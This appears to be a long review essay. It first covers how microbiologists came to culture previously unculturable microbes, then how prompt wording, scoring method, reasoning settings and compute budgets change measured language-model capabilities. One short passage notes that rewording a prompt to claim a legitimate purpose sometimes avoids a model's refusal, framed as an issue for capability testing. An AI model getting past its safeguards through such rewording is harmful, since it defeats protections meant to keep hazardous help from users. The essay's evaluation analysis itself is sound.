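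Kell and colleagues interpret this as bet hedging. A population with a few idle cells grows slightly more slowly, but a sudden poison or famine is less likely to wipe it out. Because the cells in a colony are close relatives, a lineage can benefit even though its idle cells temporarily don't reproduce.

Dormancy can also affect almost an entire culture. Kell and others starved *Micrococcus luteus* until almost none of its cells could form colonies, then revived them with a weak medium and liquid from an old culture. The active ingredient was a protein they named resuscitation-promoting factor. It can cut bacterial cell wall material, which seems to explain at least part of its effect.

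If even a few cells in a starved culture can still divide, their growth is easily mistaken for the revival of dormant cells. The researchers guarded against this by diluting the culture until each tube contained few cells. Suppose one cell in 10,000 can still grow unaided, and each of 100 tubes receives 100 cells. Only about one tube should then show growth. If 60 do, dormant cells must have revived in most of them. As Kell and colleagues acknowledge, it is still difficult to distinguish a dormant cell that revives from an injured one that recovers.

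Microbiologists often call cells that show signs of life but form no colonies "viable but nonculturable". Potgieter and colleagues regard the phrase as a contradiction because they define a viable microbe as one that observably reproduces. By their definition, a cell that does not reproduce is either dormant or dead, and only reviving it can show which. In their view, dyes and chemical tests measure only the presence of a dye or chemical. For example, if the total ATP (the molecule that cells use to carry energy) in a culture falls by half, every cell may have lost half its supply, or half the cells may have lost all of it.

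The objection is sound as far as measurement goes, but much of the dispute is about the word "viable". Someone who uses it to mean "metabolically active" can say without contradiction that a viable cell does not grow. Kell and colleagues themselves cite metabolism in cells that do not divide as a reason to doubt that most missing cells are dead. But calling these cells viable in that sense does not establish whether they can return to growth, which is what matters for the plate count.

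Researchers also disagree about what wakes a dormant cell. Epstein's scout hypothesis holds that cells wake at random, whatever the conditions. A cell that wakes can found a new population if conditions are good, but it probably dies if they are bad. If this is right, many cells form no colony on a plate because they do not happen to wake during the incubation, and a colony that appears after weeks may belong to an ordinary, fast-growing species.

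Several findings suggest that chance is not the whole explanation. In *M. luteus*, a specific protein triggers revival. Seo and colleagues argue that the delay before growth can't be all that mattered, because clumped and dispersed droplets should then have given similar results. Kato, Yamagishi and colleagues found that representative strains from their late colonies did grow slowly and poorly. These findings don't rule out random waking in some cells, since a population could contain both scouts and cells that wait for a signal.

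### Dead cells

Kell and colleagues give four reasons for ranking death as the least likely explanation. They argue that a microbe found in a place must have been able to grow there fairly recently, and that evolution would hardly favour cells that cannot reproduce. These two arguments show only that the cells were once alive, and the cells could have died since. The other two arguments are stronger. Many cells that do not divide still metabolise, and careful methods have revived a large share of the microbes from some environments, including the gut.

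Bellali and colleagues tested this directly on fresh stool from eight healthy adults. They stained the bacteria with two dyes, one of which enters cells with damaged membranes, and used a sorting machine to separate live, injured and dead cells. Then they identified the bacteria in each group from their 16S genes. Of 1,020 taxa, 285 (28%) appeared only among dead or injured cells. About two-thirds of these taxa had never been cultured.

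They also tried to culture the same samples under 58 different conditions. The sequencing detected 882 taxa that did not appear in these cultures. Of those, 86 occurred only among dead cells, 99 only among injured cells, and 141 only among live cells. The other 556 occurred in more than one group. Death therefore explains some of the missing taxa, but probably not most.

Leaving out the dead and injured cells raised the overall share of sequences from cultured species only slightly, from 67% to 71%.

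Some of the cells classed as dead may have been alive in the gut. Many of the taxa in the dead or injured group were anaerobic, and Bellali and colleagues suspect that handling the stool in air killed some of them. They cite two genetic studies in which uncultured gut species lacked genes that protect against oxygen damage. The protocol would have killed these cells, much as peroxide in a plate can, and gentler handling might have saved them. The dyes are also imperfect evidence, since an injured cell may recover.

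Rarity also matters, because a taxon represented by only a few sequences can easily turn up in just one of the three groups by chance, or be missing from culture because nobody picked one of its colonies. In the eight samples combined, every species with more than 13,152 sequences had already been cultured by someone, and the uncultured species were much rarer.

Cells that were dead before collection cannot grow, whatever the medium, neighboring microbes or waiting time. If 300 of the 1,000 cells in the pond-water example had died in the pond, even a perfect protocol could produce at most 700 colonies, and the 300 missing colonies would not reflect a hidden ability to grow.

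## How were the missing growth conditions found?

Even if 300 of the cells in the pond-water example were dead, 695 living ones did not grow. Microbiologists rarely knew in advance what such cells lacked. The simplest changes to try were giving the cells less food and more time to grow.

### Weaker media and longer waits

*Cultivating marine bacteria under laboratory conditions* describes an experiment with water from a rock pond on the Portuguese coast. The researchers spread the water on 22 versions of agar plate and counted colonies for six weeks. By their microscope count, each plate received about 2,100 living cells. They used five of the media at three strengths, with these numbers of colonies:

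| Medium | Full strength | Diluted 10-fold | Diluted 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptic soy agar | 0 | 22 | 35 |
| Thioglycollate | 1 | 24 | 28 |
| Blood agar | 0 | 12 | 20 |
| Potato dextrose agar | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Mueller-Hinton | 0 | 31 | 14 |

Dilution helped in every case, but even the best of these plates grew less than 2% of the cells. Marine agar, a rich medium with the salts of seawater, produced 940 colonies at full strength, or 45% of the cells. Lack of salt was probably the larger problem, because the pond was saltier than the sea while the five media in the table contain little salt. Too much food could still do harm. A plate of sea salts and agar grew 409 colonies, but one with 5 grams of glucose per litre added grew only 12.

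Weak media also favour different organisms. *High Culturable Bacterial Diversity From a European Desert* reports that almost 80% of the strains grown from southern Spanish desert soil on a full-strength medium belonged to described species. On highly diluted media, more than 60% of the isolates were possible new species or could not be identified. Most genera appeared within two weeks, but four appeared only after a month.

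Waiting gives fast-growing colonies on a shared plate time to spread over slow ones. Researchers can avoid this by giving each cell its own container.

### Dilution to extinction

In dilution to extinction, researchers dilute a sample until a small volume holds only a few cells, ideally one, and then divide it among many wells of liquid. A slow-growing cell alone in a well has no competitors. Don Button and colleagues used natural water as the medium, which also supplied compounds from the cells' habitat at about their usual concentrations. *Artificial Seawater Media Facilitate Cultivating Members of the Microbial Majority* credits the method's success to combining isolation with a natural medium.

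*High-Throughput Methods for Culturing Microorganisms in Very-Low-Nutrient Media* (Connon and Giovannoni, 2002) reports that Button's group had grown 2% to 60% of the cells in some marine waters, but that the work was slow and yielded few isolates. Connon and Giovannoni sped it up by using plates with 48 wells, each holding 1 ml of sterilised seawater from the Oregon coast and an average of one to five cells. They kept the plates at 16°C for three weeks, then filtered a fifth of the liquid from each well, stained it and looked for cells under a microscope.

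This let them detect as few as 1,300 cells per ml. Half of their cultures had no more than about 30,000 cells per ml, and the densest had 1.6 million. Bacteria usually have to reach roughly ten million per ml before the liquid looks cloudy, so anyone checking the wells by eye would have recorded every culture as a failure.

Cells grew in 253 of the 2,484 wells. To work out what share of cells could grow, Connon and Giovannoni used a formula from Button's group:

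V = −ln(1 − p) ÷ X

V is the share of cells that can grow, p is the share of wells with growth, and X is the average number of cells put into each well. Each well therefore receives an average of VX cells that can grow. If cells land at random, a share e^(−VX) of the wells receives no such cells and shows no growth. This means 1 − p = e^(−VX), so V = −ln(1 − p) ÷ X. In one sample, 37 of 192 wells showed growth after receiving an average of 1.5 cells each, so p was 0.193 and V was 0.214 ÷ 1.5, or 14.3%.

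This was the highest figure in 11 samplings, and the lowest was 0.4%. The paper's abstract describes the best result as 14 to 1,400 times what traditional techniques achieve. The researchers also spread four of the samplings on agar, and in those the method's advantage ranged from 1.4 to 120 times. When Connon and Giovannoni transferred their first 143 cultures to two standard agar media, only four grew, which is clearer evidence that the method was reaching different organisms.

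### SAR11, from sequence to culture

The best-known bacteria grown by this method are SAR11, an ocean group that includes *Pelagibacter*. Stephen Giovannoni and colleagues discovered the group in 1990 through unfamiliar 16S genes in water from the Sargasso Sea. Later surveys found it in nearly every sample of open seawater, where it accounted for about a quarter of all ribosomal genes, but nobody managed to grow it for 12 years after its discovery.

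Giovannoni's laboratory at Oregon State University grew SAR11 in 2002. The researchers filled 288 wells with sterile seawater plus a little phosphate and ammonium, and added a mixture of sugars and other carbon compounds to some of them. They put about 22 cells in each well. After 23 days, they searched for SAR11 with short pieces of fluorescent DNA that stick to its ribosomal RNA. They found it in 18 wells, and ten of these seemed to contain nothing else. A well that starts with about 22 cells can end up with a single kind only if most of the others fail to grow.

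SAR11 took more than a day to double and did not need the added carbon compounds. Peptone, a digested protein common in laboratory media, inhibited it at a concentration of 0.001%. Standard marine agar contains about 500 times that concentration. The researchers attributed their success to pristine seawater, the large number of cultures and the ability to detect very sparse growth.

Researchers still didn't know what limited SAR11's growth. Some batches of seawater supported 250,000 cells per ml and others 3.5 million, whether or not the researchers added carbon. In 2005, Giovannoni, Tripp and colleagues reported in *Genome Streamlining in a Cosmopolitan Oceanic Bacterium* that SAR11 had complete pathways for making all 20 amino acids, which suggested that it would not need any from its surroundings.

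Researchers found a better clue in the genome when they looked at sulphur. Almost all ocean bacteria that use oxygen can take up sulphate, which is plentiful in seawater, and convert it to the reduced form that cells build into proteins. Tripp, Kitner and colleagues (2008), in *SAR11 marine bacteria require exogenous reduced sulphur for growth*, found that SAR11 lacked the genes for this conversion. They predicted that it would depend on other organisms to supply reduced sulphur, in compounds such as the amino acid methionine or DMSP, which algae make.

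They tested the prediction by adding sulphur compounds to seawater that already had an excess of other nutrients. Without the addition, SAR11 stopped growing at 1.3 million cells per ml. With 21 nanomoles per litre of one of four reduced sulphur compounds, it reached 2.6 to 4.5 million. The cells grew at about the same rate but for longer, as they would if the addition had postponed a shortage. Adding iron and 18 trace elements had made no difference.

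Tripp and colleagues estimated that the added DMSP held more than three times the sulphur the extra cells needed but only 7% of the carbon, so its carbon is unlikely to explain the extra growth.

*Nutrient requirements for growth of the extreme oligotroph 'Candidatus Pelagibacter ubique' HTCC1062* reports that this SAR11 strain also requires glycine or serine, two amino acids that the earlier reading of its genome suggested it could make. The same work produced the first culture on a defined medium, one whose ingredients are all known. Tripp (2013) reports in *The unique metabolism of SAR11 aquatic bacteria* that cells in such media can reach about a thousand times the density they reach in natural water with nothing added. A second strain needs HMP, a building block of vitamin B1. According to *Whole cell affinity for 4‐amino‐5‐hydroxymethyl‐2‐methylpyrimidine (HMP) in the marine bacterium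 Candidatus Pelagibacter*, 10 trillionths of a mole per litre is enough for it to reach full density.

SAR11 had an unrecognised need for reduced sulphur, but a lack of it probably does not explain why SAR11 had failed to grow on ordinary plates. Those plates contained peptone, which supplies plenty of reduced sulphur as methionine. However, their nutrients were more concentrated than the sea's, they did not protect SAR11 from faster-growing competitors, and they could not reveal growth of only a few thousand cells per ml. The seawater used in 2002 supplied the sulphur, although nobody yet knew that SAR11 needed it.

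### From seawater to artificial lakes

Natural water is hard to use in growth media because its composition changes with the seasons and sterilising it can damage vitamins. Salcher, Layoun and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing the uncultivated microbial majority of freshwater ecosystems into culture*, replaced it with three artificial media containing about as much carbon as lake water. They filled 6,144 wells with these media, added to each well about one cell from one of 14 Central European lakes, and waited six to eight weeks.

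They obtained 627 pure strains, including members of 15 of the 30 most abundant genera. On average, the genera they cultured made up 52% of the microbes in the surface water and 28% of those in the deep water. Another 344 cultures grew at first but stopped after several transfers to fresh medium.

About 12.6% of the cells grew, slightly less than in Connon and Giovannoni's best sample. The two rates are only loosely comparable because the waters differ, but much of the increase in the number of cultures must have come from using more wells. Salcher and colleagues also found that six strains adapted to scarce food grew about as fast in much richer media. For these strains, unlike for SAR11, separation from other cells may have mattered more than low nutrient levels.

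Researchers also adapt the method to find microbes with a particular way of life. *A nirK–cbb3 genomic region links SAR11 to nitrogen loss* (2026) describes an experiment in which cells from an oxygen-poor layer 225 metres below the surface off Namibia were placed in 576 wells of filtered seawater. The researchers added thiosulphate, a sulphur compound, as an energy source for bacteria that might use nitrogen compounds in place of oxygen.

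### Growing cells where they live

Another approach is to return the cells to their own soil or mud, sealed in a diffusion chamber, typically a ring with a membrane on each side. The membranes' pores let dissolved substances through but are too small for cells, so the cells inside can receive a nutrient or signal that nobody has identified.

The isolation chip, or ichip, combines hundreds of these chambers. *Strategies Used for the Discovery of New Microbial Metabolites with Antibiotic Activity* describes it as a plastic plate with 384 holes, usually one millimetre wide, between two membranes. Researchers dip the plate into a suspension of cells dilute enough to leave about one cell in each hole. They then let the agar in the holes set, attach the membranes and put the device back into the environment.

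*Discovery pipelines for marine resources* reports that the ichip recovers many times as many microbes as standard methods. *Screening of Marine Bioactive Antimicrobial Compounds for Plant Pathogens* says it recovers around 40% of the species in seawater and 50% of those in soil. These figures make more sense as the share of loaded cells that grew, because a device with 384 holes could hardly sample half the species in a soil.

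The ichip's best-known product is teixobactin, an antibiotic that researchers announced in 2015. It comes from *Eleftheria terrae*, a soil bacterium that nobody had cultured before, and it kills other bacteria by binding to building blocks of their cell walls. *Emerging microfluidic technologies for microbiome research* notes that the soil came from a grassy field and that bacteria showed no detectable resistance to the antibiotic. That finding comes from laboratory tests, and bacteria could still become resistant.

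Microbes that grow in an ichip may still fail to grow in the laboratory. *iChip increases the success of cultivation of TBT-resistant and TBT-degrading bacteria*, a study of polluted estuary mud, reports that some stopped growing when the researchers moved them to a synthetic medium. In *An enhanced domestication method for uncultured bacteria*, Morrison, Jackson and colleagues (2026) try to ease this move by gradually exposing the cells to laboratory medium. Their 3D-printed plate connects small growth chambers to a reservoir with a continuous flow of medium. If cells adapt over many generations, some of the improvement in growth could come from genetic change.

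It is also unclear how much the natural setting contributes. Berdy, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse cultivation strategies are necessary to capture microbial diversity*, compared five devices of this kind with standard plates, using sediment they had collected from a lake in Greenland in 2014. Of the 155 species-like groups they isolated, 62 came only from the devices and 49 only from the plates.

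The researchers took 770 isolates from the devices and only 319 from ordinary plates in air, so they were more likely to find rare groups in the devices. But nearly everything that grew in the devices then had to grow on the same three agar media as the other samples, so a microbe that could grow only in the mud would have gone unrecorded. The results support Berdy and colleagues' advice to combine methods, but not a general claim that cells grow best in their natural environment.

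Incubation in the environment can reduce the variety of microbes that grow. Pope, Cartmell and colleagues buried bacteria in a Canadian harbour for a week (*Microencapsulation and in situ incubation methodology for the cultivation of marine bacteria*, 2022), and the number of groups they could culture fell by between 43% and 48%. The cells shared compartments, unlike those in an ichip, so fast growers may have taken over. *Verrucomicrobia*, which are hard to culture, appeared only after burial, but this could have been chance because each treatment yielded fewer than 40 isolates.

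### Trying many conditions at once

In culturomics, researchers spread the same sample over many combinations of medium, gas and treatment, then identify thousands of colonies by comparing the masses of their proteins with a library. *Extensive culturomics of 8 healthy samples enhances metagenomics efficiency* traces the method to a 2012 study of the human gut that used 212 conditions. That study added 174 species to those known from the gut, including 31 that were new to science.

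The researchers then looked for conditions they could drop. They reduced the 212 to 70, and later to the 18 that worked best, which let them process many more samples. By 2016 they had added another 531 species to the list of gut species.

The group used these 18 conditions and 40 others on the eight stool samples that Bellali and colleagues also studied. In 22 of the 40, they treated the stool with alcohol to select for bacteria that form spores. They examined 238,092 colonies and identified 495 species, or about one for every 480 colonies. Sequencing missed 330 of the cultured species but detected 197 bacterial species that the group had not cultured.

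This approach can succeed even if no one knows why a microbe had failed to grow before. The shortlist identifies 18 useful recipes but doesn't show why they work.

### Reading a microbe's needs from its genome

Researchers can sometimes piece together much of a microbe's genome from DNA in its environment before anyone has grown it. Liu and colleagues describe an early success with *Leptospirillum*, a bacterium found in a mine's acidic drainage. One uncultured group had genes for using nitrogen gas, while a related group in the same community seemed to lack them. Researchers prepared a medium with nitrogen gas as the only nitrogen source, and the uncultured group grew.

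Researchers wanted to grow WG-1, an uncultured bacterium that was common in the gut of the tammar wallaby. They had reconstructed about two-thirds of its genome, which contained genes for digesting starch, getting nitrogen from urea and, apparently, resisting the antibiotic bacitracin. A medium containing starch, urea and bacitracin enriched the bacterium enough for the researchers to isolate it.

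Both recipes worked at least partly by holding back competitors. The wallaby bacterium, for instance, tolerated an antibiotic better than its neighbours did, though nothing suggests that it needed the drug. By contrast, the genome of the Whipple's disease bacterium showed which nine amino acids the medium had to supply. The new medium supported three strains that had previously grown only in human cells, plus a new one from a patient.

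Researchers can also use a microbe's genome to capture its cells. In "reverse genomics", they use the genome to predict a protein on the microbe's surface, make antibodies that stick to it and use them to pull the cells out of a mixture. Lewis, Tahon and colleagues report in *Innovations to culturing the uncultured microbial majority* that this method yielded three species of Saccharibacteria from human saliva, together with the bacteria they live on.

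Predictions from genomes can fail because many genes have unknown functions. Liu and colleagues note that this is true of almost half the genes in one major database. Jiménez and colleagues consider genome-based media an established approach for certain communities with few species, but say nobody has applied it systematically to new species known only from environmental DNA. They propose using machine learning to predict what microbes need to grow and to design media, but have not yet tested the whole procedure.

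### Understanding, persistence and what still resists

Most of these successes required some understanding of what the microbes needed, but seldom a complete one. For SAR11, the theory that ocean microbes are adapted to scarcity led researchers to the right kind of medium. They then used hundreds of wells to culture it, and identified its sulphur requirement only six years later. Researchers cultured gut microbes mostly by trying many conditions. The mine is the clearest case of researchers making a specific prediction before they cultured the microbe.

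Culturing a microbe through persistence alone can take years. Lewis and colleagues report that the first culture of an Asgard archaeon took 12 years, partly because the organism grows extremely slowly, and still contained a second species. Asgard archaea are the archaea most closely related to animals, plants and fungi. *Mining Microbial Dark Matter* counts 66 previously uncultured or hard-to-culture microbes that researchers have obtained since 2009 by adjusting conditions to favour them.

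Researchers still cannot grow many microbes in the lab. Salcher and colleagues failed to grow several phyla that are abundant in deep lake water, including Chloroflexota and Planctomycetota. Jiménez and colleagues list Patescibacteriota and Sysuimicrobiota among the phyla most wanted in culture. Saccharibacteria belong to Patescibacteriota and depend on a host, which suggests that some other members of the phylum may never grow alone.

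One verified culture is enough to prove that a microbe can grow in the laboratory, however many earlier attempts failed. Researchers have to check that the culture contains the right organism and not a contaminant, as Giovannoni's group did with its fluorescent DNA. The 12 years of failed attempts to grow SAR11 showed only that it did not grow under the conditions people had tried.

Failure to grow a microbe may not rule out the conditions that were tried. Suppose a microbe makes up 1% of the cells in a lake, and one in ten of its cells can grow in a certain medium. A well that receives one random cell then has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing a culture of it. With 288 wells, there is a 75% chance of getting no culture. With 6,144 wells, that chance falls to 0.2%, so failure would be strong evidence that the microbe grows less readily in that medium than supposed. It would still be almost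 no evidence about how the microbe would grow in a different medium or beside a living partner.

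## How much does the prompt change what a model is seen to do?

Microbiologists grew SAR11 by changing its conditions without altering its genes. The prompt is the easiest condition to change for a language model. Testers measure its effect by varying only the wording of the request and the required answer format, while keeping the model, its tools and its token budget the same.

### Why wording matters

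A language model learns to predict the next token in a text, and it answers a question by continuing the text that contains it. Suppose a model with only this training receives the line "What is the capital of Peru?" Such lines often come from quizzes, so "What is the capital of Chile?" is a plausible continuation. The model may fail to produce "Lima" even if it would have done so with a different prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares the use of early language models to "intelligent autocomplete". Testers often put a few solved questions before the new one, which made an answer in the same style the most likely continuation.

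Wording can also change how a model arrives at an answer. Suppose a problem asks how many rolls a baker has left after making 4 trays of 12 and selling 30. A model that must answer immediately has to produce 18 without writing any intermediate steps. If it first writes that 4 × 12 = 48, the 48 becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it only has to subtract 30.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised the score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. The added sentence was the same for every problem, so it could not have given away particular answers. The model's parameters were also unchanged, so the 17.7% score understated what the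 model could do on MultiArith by at least 61 percentage points.

Wording alone may not deserve all the credit. The added sentence made the model write more before answering, so it also used more tokens.

Changes in formatting can matter without any such explanation. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that small changes to capital letters, spaces or separators in a prompt could significantly affect performance, according to *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Meta. Small, old models can be extremely sensitive to wording. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that swapping one object phrase for another changed the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, by 85 percentage points on a task that involved working out who receives something in a sentence about two people.

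### When writing out steps became standard

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps whether or not the prompt requests them. Testers once had to discover that written steps helped, but they can now choose a reasoning setting. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes tests of six models from May 2025 to March 2026, all set to high reasoning effort and allowed 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call.

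The change resembles autoclaving phosphate separately from the agar, which lets more cells grow. But developers changed the models as well as the test conditions. A reasoning model has had further training, so its high score does not show what an older model could have done with a better prompt.

Testers can also lose the benefit of reasoning by turning it down. Romanou and colleagues note that many evaluations run OpenAI's GPT-5 with minimal reasoning because more reasoning takes more computing power. The resulting scores may understate what GPT-5 can do, as the 17.7% score did for text-davinci-002, though the gap may not be as large.

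### Correct answers marked wrong

Some apparent effects of wording come from how answers are scored. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common methods. In exact match, a program looks for the answer in a fixed form, such as "(C)", and may give no credit for a correct answer in any other form. In log-likelihood scoring, the program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, often just the letters A to D, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice, without reading a reply. If the model would naturally begin with "The correct answer is", all four letters may be improbable as its first word, and their ranking may reveal little about which answer it would have given.

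Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested how much these methods exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that differed in wording and answer format. Where they could, they scored each reply both by the usual rules and with a judge, a second language model that compares the reply with the correct answer.

The largest difference they highlighted was for Gemma-2, a small Google model, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so a tester who used only the worst template could have concluded that Gemma-2 was guessing.

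Using a judge changed what was marked as well as how it was marked, because the judge assessed written replies, whereas log-likelihood scoring had compared probabilities. Still, Gemma-2's written answers were about equally accurate under every template, so most of the variation came from the method of testing. A judge model is not essential, since a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

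A stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Gemma-2 answered 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly with at least one template and wrongly with at least one other. This happened on 48% of the questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Guessing could explain many of the changes on GPQA Diamond, because its questions are multiple-choice. It is a weaker explanation on MATH, where GPT-4.1-mini had to produce its own answers and its results varied on 32% of the questions.

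### Rewording and typing errors

Better scoring does not remove every effect of the prompt. Romanou and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that should have left the correct answers unchanged. A judge model and human annotators checked samples and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table shows how many percentage points two commercial models lost under the worst variant of each kind of change, averaged over the benchmarks.

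| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, spacing and other word-level changes | 6.49 | 9.32 |
| Added context, such as a persona or emotional phrase | 1.56 | 4.75 |
| Extra characters around the prompt | 1.87 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.38 | 5.66 |

Typing errors lowered scores the most, but a careful tester would not put them in a benchmark. Paraphrasing is closer to the choice that testers face, and it barely lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score. GPT-5's score fell more, perhaps partly because it was set to minimal reasoning. The researchers also ran each test only once, so they could not separate the effects of prompts from random variation in the replies.

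When Claude wrote out its reasoning in a separate test of prompts with typing errors, missing words and extra spaces, its accuracy improved, but its average loss from the altered prompts fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Writing out reasoning may therefore raise a model's score without making the score much less sensitive to the prompt.

### An ability that plain prompts did not reach

Rewording a prompt can reveal an ability only if at least one wording elicits it. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) studied image generators that became able to produce the right picture before ordinary prompts could elicit it.

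Researchers trained small models on images of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. They then tested whether the models could combine what they had learned to draw small blue circles, which were not in the training images. The prompts were numbers specifying size and colour, not sentences.

The researchers saved versions of each model during training and tested them with plain prompts and two other methods. One method exaggerated the colour in the prompt, for instance by changing its red, green and blue values from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7. The other strengthened the component for "blue" inside the model and left the prompt unchanged.

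In five training runs, both methods consistently produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps onward. Plain prompts worked after about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others.

The special methods do not seem to have supplied the ability themselves, because they failed earlier in training even though they pushed towards blue in the same way. Both began to work at about the same point. The researchers also took the part of a fully trained model that processes the prompt and put it into earlier versions. Plain prompts then worked from about the same point as the special methods. This suggests that the earlier versions could already combine the concepts but did not yet connect the plain prompt to them correctly.

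Park and colleagues found a similar gap with CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Plain prompts failed to produce images of women with hats even after two million training steps, while changes inside the model began to produce them at around 500,000 steps.

These experiments show that a plain prompt can miss an ability, but not how often this happens in large language models. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts were simple and that most of their data were artificial. They also knew which ability to look for and how to strengthen "blue". Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually cannot change its internal state.

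### Refusals and the chat format

A model may also fail a test because it declines to answer. Developers train chat models to refuse some dangerous requests, and a benchmark that gives no credit for refusals treats them like wrong answers. Suppose a model receives 100 questions about hazardous chemicals, refuses 40 and correctly answers 48 of the other 60. It scores 48%, but without refusals it could have scored anywhere from 48% to 88%. We can't assume that its 80% success rate on the questions it answered would hold for the ones it refused, because those may have been harder.

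Rewording a prompt, for example to explain a legitimate purpose, sometimes avoids a refusal. Testers can also use a version of the model that its developer trained to comply, but that version has different parameters, so its score may not apply exactly to the model that refused.

The chat format is another condition of the test. Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. Without these markers, the input is less like those conversations, and the model may respond differently.

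Commercial services usually add the markers themselves, and outside testers may have no way to remove them. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) reports tests of four leading developers' services in July 2026. xAI's service for continuing raw text rejected the request with the message "Raw sampling is not supported for reasoning models", and neither xAI's nor Anthropic's service returned the probabilities needed for log-likelihood scoring. Outside testers who use these services therefore avoid one source of scoring errors, but they can't check whether xAI's reasoning models would do better outside a chat.

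### Thousands of problems, mostly with one prompt

OpenAI's mathematics release of 6 October 2026 shows that a model can produce impressive results without a carefully tuned prompt for each problem. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

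*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and gives special cases for another 27%. Complete proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, accompany 42%. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026), too few to change the overall result.

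Earlier, in February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least five of the proofs were probably correct and describes an appendix of prompts that simulate its staff's "manual interactions" with the models. The October results needed much less help from people. But the problems and models differed, so the comparison does not measure how much the prompting contributed in February.

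Prompt wording may have affected the results in the October release. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, and a single prompt can contain a lot of advice. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues estimate this very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. That much computing may have achieved much of what once required skilled prompting.

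The release also doesn't show that a single prompt revealed everything the model could do. More than 3,600 problems produced no published result, and a different prompt might have helped with some of them, so the 372 successes are a lower bound on what the model could achieve on that set.

Wording can also influence which results a model looks for. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt from Anthropic's research on cryptographic weaknesses that told Claude "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The instruction set a more ambitious goal, but nobody can tell whether it improved the findings without a run that omitted it.

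### The size of the effect now

Most recent measurements show how much a bad prompt can lower a model's score, but judging whether a standard test understates the model's ability requires knowing how much a better prompt can raise that score.

For each kind of change to the prompt, Romanou and colleagues report the loss from the original prompt to the worst variant and the spread between the best and worst variants. Subtracting the loss from the spread gives a rough estimate of how far the best variant beat the original. For Claude Opus 4.5, the largest average gain was 1.45 percentage points, from adding extra characters around the prompt, while paraphrasing gained only 0.06. GPT-5's largest gain was 0.83 points. The real gains may be smaller, because picking the best of several variants favours lucky results.

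*More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) describes an attempt to write the best possible prompt, which none of the changes above was. As part of a study of what readers highlight, newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, ranked the sentences on a page by importance. A prompt written specifically with readers in mind did not help. This was an exploratory check on one narrow task, but it agrees with the small gains from rewording.

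A tester can't reliably pick the best wording in advance. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods were poor at predicting which slight rewordings would succeed. Trying several prompts is therefore safer than relying on one, especially when the result on a single question matters.

For strong models on short questions with sound scoring, sensibly rewording a competent standard prompt now probably raises the average score by at most one or two percentage points. Poor wording can still lower the score by about six points, as paraphrasing did for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Both effects are far smaller than the 61 points that text-davinci-002 gained from one added sentence. The two smaller figures come from multiple-choice tests and may not hold for long research tasks, where the prompt can determine what the model tries to do.

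## How much more do models do with a larger budget, more attempts and better tools?

Rewording a prompt adds little to a strong model's average score, but a larger token budget, another attempt or different tools can add much more. The most thorough evidence on budgets and attempts comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a June 2026 study of 12 models and seven benchmarks by Jessica McFadyen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models.

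### Longer runs on the same tasks

The researchers ran six of the models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many fields. TerminalBench involves tasks at a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Pro involves changes to real software, and HealthBench scores medical advice against physicians' criteria. For the other two benchmarks, which tested hacking, the researchers reused runs that AISI had collected.

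The researchers changed three conditions on the five main benchmarks. They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 30 million per run. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so whenever a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with its own summary. The model could also submit new answers up to 999 times. A run ended early if a second model judged that at least three answers in a row were the same.

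Each model ran ten times on every task. In five runs, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. On every benchmark except HealthBench, the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was correct.

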